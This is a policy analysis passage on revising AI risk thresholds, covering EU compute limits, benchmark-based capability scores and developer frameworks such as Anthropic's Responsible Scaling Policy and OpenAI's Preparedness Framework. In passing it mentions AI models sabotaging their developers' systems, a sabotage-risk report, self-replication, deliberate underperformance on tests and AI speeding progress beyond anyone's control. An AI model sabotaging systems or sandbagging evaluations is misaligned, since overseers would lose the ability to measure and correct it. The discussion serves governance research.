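| What the threshold should preserve | Equivalent of 10^25 in December 2026 | 10^26 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, if efficiency doubles each year | 1.25 × 10^24 | 80 times too high |
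| Capability, if efficiency triples each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 270 times too high |
| Place among the best models, if their compute grows at the slow pace that followed GPT-4 | At most 3.7 × 10^25 | At least 2.7 times too high |
| A fifth of the largest run on Epoch AI's list | 9 × 10^25 | About right |
| Place among the largest runs, if they grow four- to fivefold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 | 6 to 13 times too low |

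If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods, which is 54 times the compute of the largest training run at that time. The multiple is very uncertain, but even at the slower rate it is 16. The new threshold would therefore leave out models considerably more capable than any that existed when the negotiators agreed on the old one.

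The second test shows that most of this loosening has already happened. At the threefold rate, three years of better methods account for a factor of 27 in the 270-fold gap, and the proposed act would add the remaining factor of 10. The 30% margion on compute estimates adds a little more, since the provider of a 1.4 × 10^26 model could honestly report 9.8 × 10^25. At worst, the formal changes since 2023 would amount to a 14-fold rise, although the Commission would present them as tenfold.

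The third test is about the models between the two numbers. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 53 of them, and their abilities vary widely. In the system cards published with its models, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk of helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as low in 2024, and GPT-4.5's as medium in February 2025. In August 2025 it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" for biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company had also revised its scale since rating GPT-4.5.

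Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP each, and that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. Compute does not show which models in this range are dangerous, because some look fairly harmless and at least one was advanced enough for its developer to add special safeguards. Epoch AI's list ends too early to show which of the leading models of 2026 are in the range.

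A model like GPT-5 would stay in the class because of its capabilities. The models most likely to drop out of it therefore come from less prominent companies, and outsiders are less likely to have tested them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had at least been collecting data from the bank for over a year when it failed.

On the fourth test, the strongest evidence for 10^26 is the Joint Research Centre study, which concludes that many models between 10^25 and 10^26 are older and probably pose no systemic risk. But Erben and colleagues wrote that the field changes so fast that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. GPT-5 also came out after their study. Providers above 10^25 have had to evaluate their models since August 2025, so the Commission could get better evidence by asking for the results and publishing a summary covering every model between 10^25 and 10^26.

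The fifth test reveals a weakness that the Commission could partly fix. Returning to 10^25 would require a second delegated act, which would take about four to seven months plus drafting time. Designating one dangerous model would be quicker once somebody had found it. Neither measure would recover model weights that the developer had published in the meantime. The Commission could shorten the delay by drafting the reversing act in advance. It could also regularly ask providers with models between the two thresholds for the compute records that most of them must keep anyway.

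Given these results, raising a frontier threshold to 10^26 is a reasonable correction, though it would greatly reduce the original protection against models of a given ability. The Commission could defend the change by publishing the evaluations, stating which abilities the law would stop covering automatically, and searching for dangerous models in the middle band. Without the evaluations, the decision would resemble the 2002 increase in the export threshold, which relied on market conditions and a forecast that the government had not checked.

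### When raising the number is right

The tests are biased because they treat the original threshold as the correct one. The negotiators in 2023 knew little about which models were dangerous, and they chose 10^25 FLOP as a precaution, based roughly on the leading models of the day. If evaluations now show that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can't do anything dangerous, the original number was too low, and a reviewer who insists on restoring it is relying on a guess made with little evidence. Comparing a revised threshold with the original shows how far the law has moved, but not whether the change was a mistake. Only the third and fourth tests can show that, and they depend on evidence that regulators rarely collect.

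Supporters of a higher threshold also argue that an overloaded regulator protects nobody. Cash reporting supports this argument, since the limit has become about seven times stricter and has produced a mass of reports that investigators mostly ignore. So does the Silicon Valley Bank review, which found that supervisors failed to appreciate some of the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make it fix others. If the EU's AI Office has to read the safety reports of 77 models, it may miss a serious problem in one of them, and it might protect people better by examining 24 models thoroughly.

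The argument is weaker where providers carry most of the duties, as they do in the EU. The AI Office can examine the 24 riskiest models first while the providers of the other 53 still have to meet their duties. The cash limit involves millions of reports a year, while the EU threshold covers a few dozen models from perhaps a few dozen companies, so sorting them by risk should be manageable. The AI Office would be overloaded only at a much lower threshold, such as the fixed-capability figure of 3.7 × 10^23.

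Refusing ever to raise a threshold is also risky. If the heaviest duties apply to weak models, the whole law looks unreasonable, and companies can cite those models to argue for abolishing it. Regular, well-documented increases may protect a frontier threshold better, because they give critics less reason to demand a single large increase.

Protection can also fall when a rule stays the same. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress regulated digital tape recorders in great detail but left music stored on computer hard drives out of its definition. Consumers then began copying music from their computers to portable MP3 players. When the music industry sued the maker of an early player, the court held that the act did not cover the device, and accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Similarly, the export limits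 on computers lost value when buyers learned to link small machines, and the old fixed level for lead lost value when scientists found that lead harmed children well below 10 micrograms.

If a compute threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of ability, leaving it unchanged in a year when efficiency triples has the same effect as tripling it while efficiency stays constant. The regulator should therefore run the tests every year, even when nobody has proposed a change.

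## Revising capability thresholds that developers write themselves

Changes to capability thresholds are harder to check than changes to compute thresholds because capability thresholds rarely include a number that anyone can look up. The EU AI Act mentions "indicators and benchmarks" for judging high-impact capabilities but names no benchmark or score. California's SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to describe the abilities that would make its models dangerous. A developer that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it, and outsiders then have to compare the old and new wording to tell whether protection has weakened.

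### Why statutes contain no test scores

Benchmarks become outdated quickly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, calls a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. The study, part of the same Joint Research Centre collection as the one on compute thresholds, proposes six benchmarks for the EU. By publication, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren already suspected that HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, was saturated and that MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was close. If they were right about HumanEval, a statutory pass mark on it would no longer have separated the best models from merely good ones.

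Scores also depend on the testing procedure. Most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate set-ups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and keeping the best of eight attempts. A model given a plain question and one attempt will do worse, so the statute would have to prescribe the procedure as well as the score. For tests in which a model carries out a task on a computer, the statute would also have to prescribe the tools.

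Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, originally relied on tests chosen in advance. The company dropped this approach in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, according to the change log in version 3.4 of the policy (2026). Since then, its staff have had to argue from whatever evidence they have.

### A capability score measured against GPT-4o

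Hobbhahn and colleagues would combine several benchmarks so that no single test decides. The regulator first collects the results of many models, weak and strong, on every benchmark. It puts the results on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of results in which the models differ most. The study treats that sum as a measure of general ability. With four benchmarks and more than 30 models, it came to:

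S = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

S is the score, P is the result on MMLU-Pro, and H is the result on HumanEval. G is the result on GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert over half an hour, and M is the result on MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems. Each result is written as a fraction, so 70% is 0.70.

The study uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as an example threshold but leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator. A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would score 0.97, just under the threshold. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.01.

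Screening out weak models early saves money. In the study's illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests, and the next step requires at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models take the expensive tests, which involve fixing real software bugs or building machine-learning systems.

A provider might make its model fail on purpose to stay out of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same scores. As a stronger safeguard, they propose that if a regulator gets much better results with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's results should count.

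The score measures how a model compares with the most advanced ones, not how dangerous it is. Another report in the collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety tests, although it describes those tests as still in development. Hobbhahn and colleagues also warn that the available models and benchmarks change fast enough to make the results unstable, and that nobody has fully established what the combined score means.

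Their proposal would need revising more often than a compute threshold does. Every six months the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks and adjust the threshold to the current leading models. The study calls lowering the threshold "counter-intuitive", because models keep improving. That view follows from targeting frontier models, and it would exempt a model as good as GPT-4o once GPT-4o no longer counted as advanced.

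Replacing a benchmark also makes new scores incomparable with old ones, because the new set has new weights and a score of 0.99 no longer means "as good as GPT-4o". The regulator can restore the comparison by running GPT-4o on the new tests, but only if OpenAI still offers the model or has deposited a copy. A law that adopted this method should require the provider of the reference model to keep it available for testing. For now the proposal is the opinion of three outside experts, and the Commission has no duty to follow it.

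### Duties to write a threshold and follow it

Any score soon becomes outdated, so legislators have mostly left capability thresholds to the companies that can test a model before release. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" (Mayer Brown, 2025). The framework must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describe what would trigger an update (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). Because the developer must comply with its own framework, its promises there are legally binding, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

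The EU reaches a similar result through a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign the code commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for them to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached.

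New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Since the rewrite that matched it to California's law, its duties on changing a framework are much the same:

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every 12 months, sooner if the framework may be inadequate | Every year | Every year |
| Reasons for a change | A change log that explains how and why | A published justification for a "material modification" | The same |
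| Deadline | Five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy | 30 days to publish | 30 days to publish |
| Who can block a change | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In all three jurisdictions, developers give notice of changes after making them. A Californian developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser version on 5 March and explain the change on 31 March. It could also decide that the change was too small to report, since SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's new office could probably define the term by rule. In the EU, regulators see every version quickly, but the public may see only a summary.

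Under California's SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it releases a model that its own framework forbids, but it can avoid this by rewriting the framework before the release. SB 53 does not require the new version to protect people as well as the old one. EU law is somewhat stronger because the AI Act itself obliges providers to reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks contain, so the AI Office could treat a loosened framework as a breach of that duty. But the EU's code of practice requires a framework to be "state of the art", which depends on what other developers do. If several developers loosened their frameworks together, the standard could fall too.

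### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted one (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), so changes to Anthropic's framework matter beyond the company.

Anthropic committed in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also wrote that if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, a set of protections against theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented" them. Version 3.0 (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, contains neither sentence.

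Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, and this promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained the risk. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy for. The company later added that it remains free to pause at other times.

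Earlier versions had already moved in this direction. Williams and Freund trace the exception for competitors back to 2023, when Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, the exception became the default, so Anthropic starts from a lower level of future safeguards and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Each of these changes was much smaller than the total change from 2023 to 2026.

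The loosening applies to future models. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It dropped its unilateral promise of security against theft by governments and now only recommends such security for the industry as a whole.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made this change, but the law may not have applied to it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A regulator that watches only the compliance framework can therefore miss the most important revision. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect, sooner than SB 53 would have required.

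### Thresholds that changed their wording

The thresholds themselves have also moved. The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for models that can do AI research, which it worries could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control:

| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic (a higher threshold covered "dramatic acceleration" of progress) |
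| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that the doubling means overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a main cause |

Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold when it was becoming harder to show that its models were below it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, and with it the commitment to publish a case that the risks of a model past that point were acceptable. The timing does not prove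 a motive, since a rewrite of that size takes longer than two weeks. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

The July wording excludes cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing, which the earlier versions left unclear. Suppose AI progress has run at ninefold a year and would now slow to threefold without AI tools. If the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace, because two years at threefold also make ninefold. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, since the observed pace has not risen. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that models could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering this part of the threshold.

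A revision can loosen a threshold in one respect and tighten it in another. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May it has covered models that can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so a model that significantly helps such a team but cannot replace a specialist no longer meets the threshold. But the February threshold concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the May threshold includes weapons about as bad. Whether the revision loosened the threshold overall depends on which change one considers more important.

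Anthropic has also tightened its policy. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it added a requirement to disclose when it removes material from the public versions of the reports. The same revision reduced the required internal audience for the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

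A developer can reduce the protection that a capability threshold requires without changing the threshold itself. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse by large numbers of users was the bigger danger and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

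### Comparing a model with those already released

Developers save work by fully testing a new model only if it is clearly more capable than an earlier one. This is risky if they always compare it with the previous release, because gains compound. Suppose a company requires a full assessment only when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the previous release. Three successive threefold gains would increase effective compute 27-fold without triggering a full assessment.

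Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one to undergo a full assessment. In the example, the second release would be ninefold ahead and would need testing. The company also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, however small.

The EU code contains a similar shortcut. If a provider's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the provider can do less, for example by skipping outside evaluators. The new model can score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, which prevents a chain of comparisons like the one above. However, models released before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, unless the provider has reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The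 baseline therefore depends partly on what companies had already released.

### Counting only the added risk

Developers also measure a model's danger by how much it adds to what people can already do. This is sensible up to a point, since a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook gives people nothing they couldn't find in a library. But the baseline moves when it includes other AI models. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers had to show that attackers could not get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". As competitors release stronger models, a model can give attackers more help and still meet the same requirement.

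Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 2% a year, and ten companies release models one after another, each raising that chance by a tenth of its level at the time. Each company adds less than half a percentage point and can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the chance to about 5.2%.

Fixing the date of the baseline solves this problem. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI compares the help a model gives people trying to make biological weapons with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. In its current threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with "the best AI models as of 2023". The tenth company in the example would then have to report the whole increase since the baseline year, unless it could show that its own model was weaker than the others.

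Under a separate clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents two companies from citing each other in turn until neither has any safeguards, but it still allows every other company to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

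The same revision removed the low and medium levels from OpenAI's scale. Under the December 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version lets OpenAI release a "High" model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A dangerous model with good safeguards could be released under either version, but readers can no longer see a model move from low to medium, which used to give some warning before it reached a threshold.

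Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows added-risk reasoning under conditions. If that reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its competitors compare and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, which gives outsiders claims they can dispute.

The reasoning applies much better to misuse than to accidents. Someone refused by one company's model may turn to another's, so the refusal may achieve little. But if a company's own model sabotages its systems, the harm is no smaller because a competitor's model might do the same.

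### The developers' reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but reply that by the same logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also argue that a pause would have shown governments, as no report can, that the risk was serious.

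The other main reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive by separating the finding from those consequences. A critic can answer that this also makes the finding less useful, because Anthropic can now report a high risk and carry on.

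The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow Anthropic closely believe it went back on its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, are more forgiving and prefer an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. Their preference is reasonable for a voluntary policy, but it is a poor argument for letting companies write the thresholds in a law, since it assumes that they will abandon thresholds that become burdensome.

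Better evidence is the most respectable reason for revising a threshold, and it is sometimes a sound one. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the company had first specified, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The company replaced the threshold with a trigger for more testing. But in such cases the company gathers the evidence, interprets it and benefits from the conclusion, and outsiders can judge the revision only by the reasons the company chooses to publish.

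### What a regulator could do that a developer cannot

A regulator could require developers to get approval before loosening their frameworks. It would need to exempt changes that make a framework stricter, because Anthropic put five versions into force in less than five months of 2026, and waiting for approval would have delayed its trust's new powers along with everything else. Stricter changes could take effect at once, while looser ones would wait 60 days to give the regulator time to object. For changes that do both, such as the one to the weapons threshold, the developer could keep the old wording alongside the new until the regulator decided. The AI Office would need staff who can judge such wording, and a company might later cite the approval as a defence if something went wrong.

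Keeping the original threshold on record would be much less burdensome. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for many small revisions, but its log lists none for version 3.0, where one would have been most useful. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 and before it was rewritten, required developers to keep every revision, with its date, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. A regulator could go further and require a developer to judge its next three models by both the old threshold and the new one. Anthropic would then have had to keep reporting whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher, and readers could see whether a model fell below the threshold only because the wording had changed.

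Outside review currently depends mostly on the company. Under version 3.0, a review was compulsory only if a model was "highly capable" and the public report omitted important information. Anthropic decided whether both conditions were met and selected the reviewers. It defends the narrow requirement by noting that no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to use such organisations would help to create them, and a legal requirement covering every large developer would create far more demand. The regulator could choose the reviewers and charge developers for them, as New York already charges developers for the cost of running its law.

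Only a regulator can answer the argument from competition, because it can bind competitors as well. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A regulator could set a minimum threshold that no framework may fall below, with a fixed date for any comparison, and leave developers free to be stricter. That would remove the advantage of loosening first, at least among companies that sell in the regulator's territory. Companies in the EU would still cite competition from any company that stayed out.
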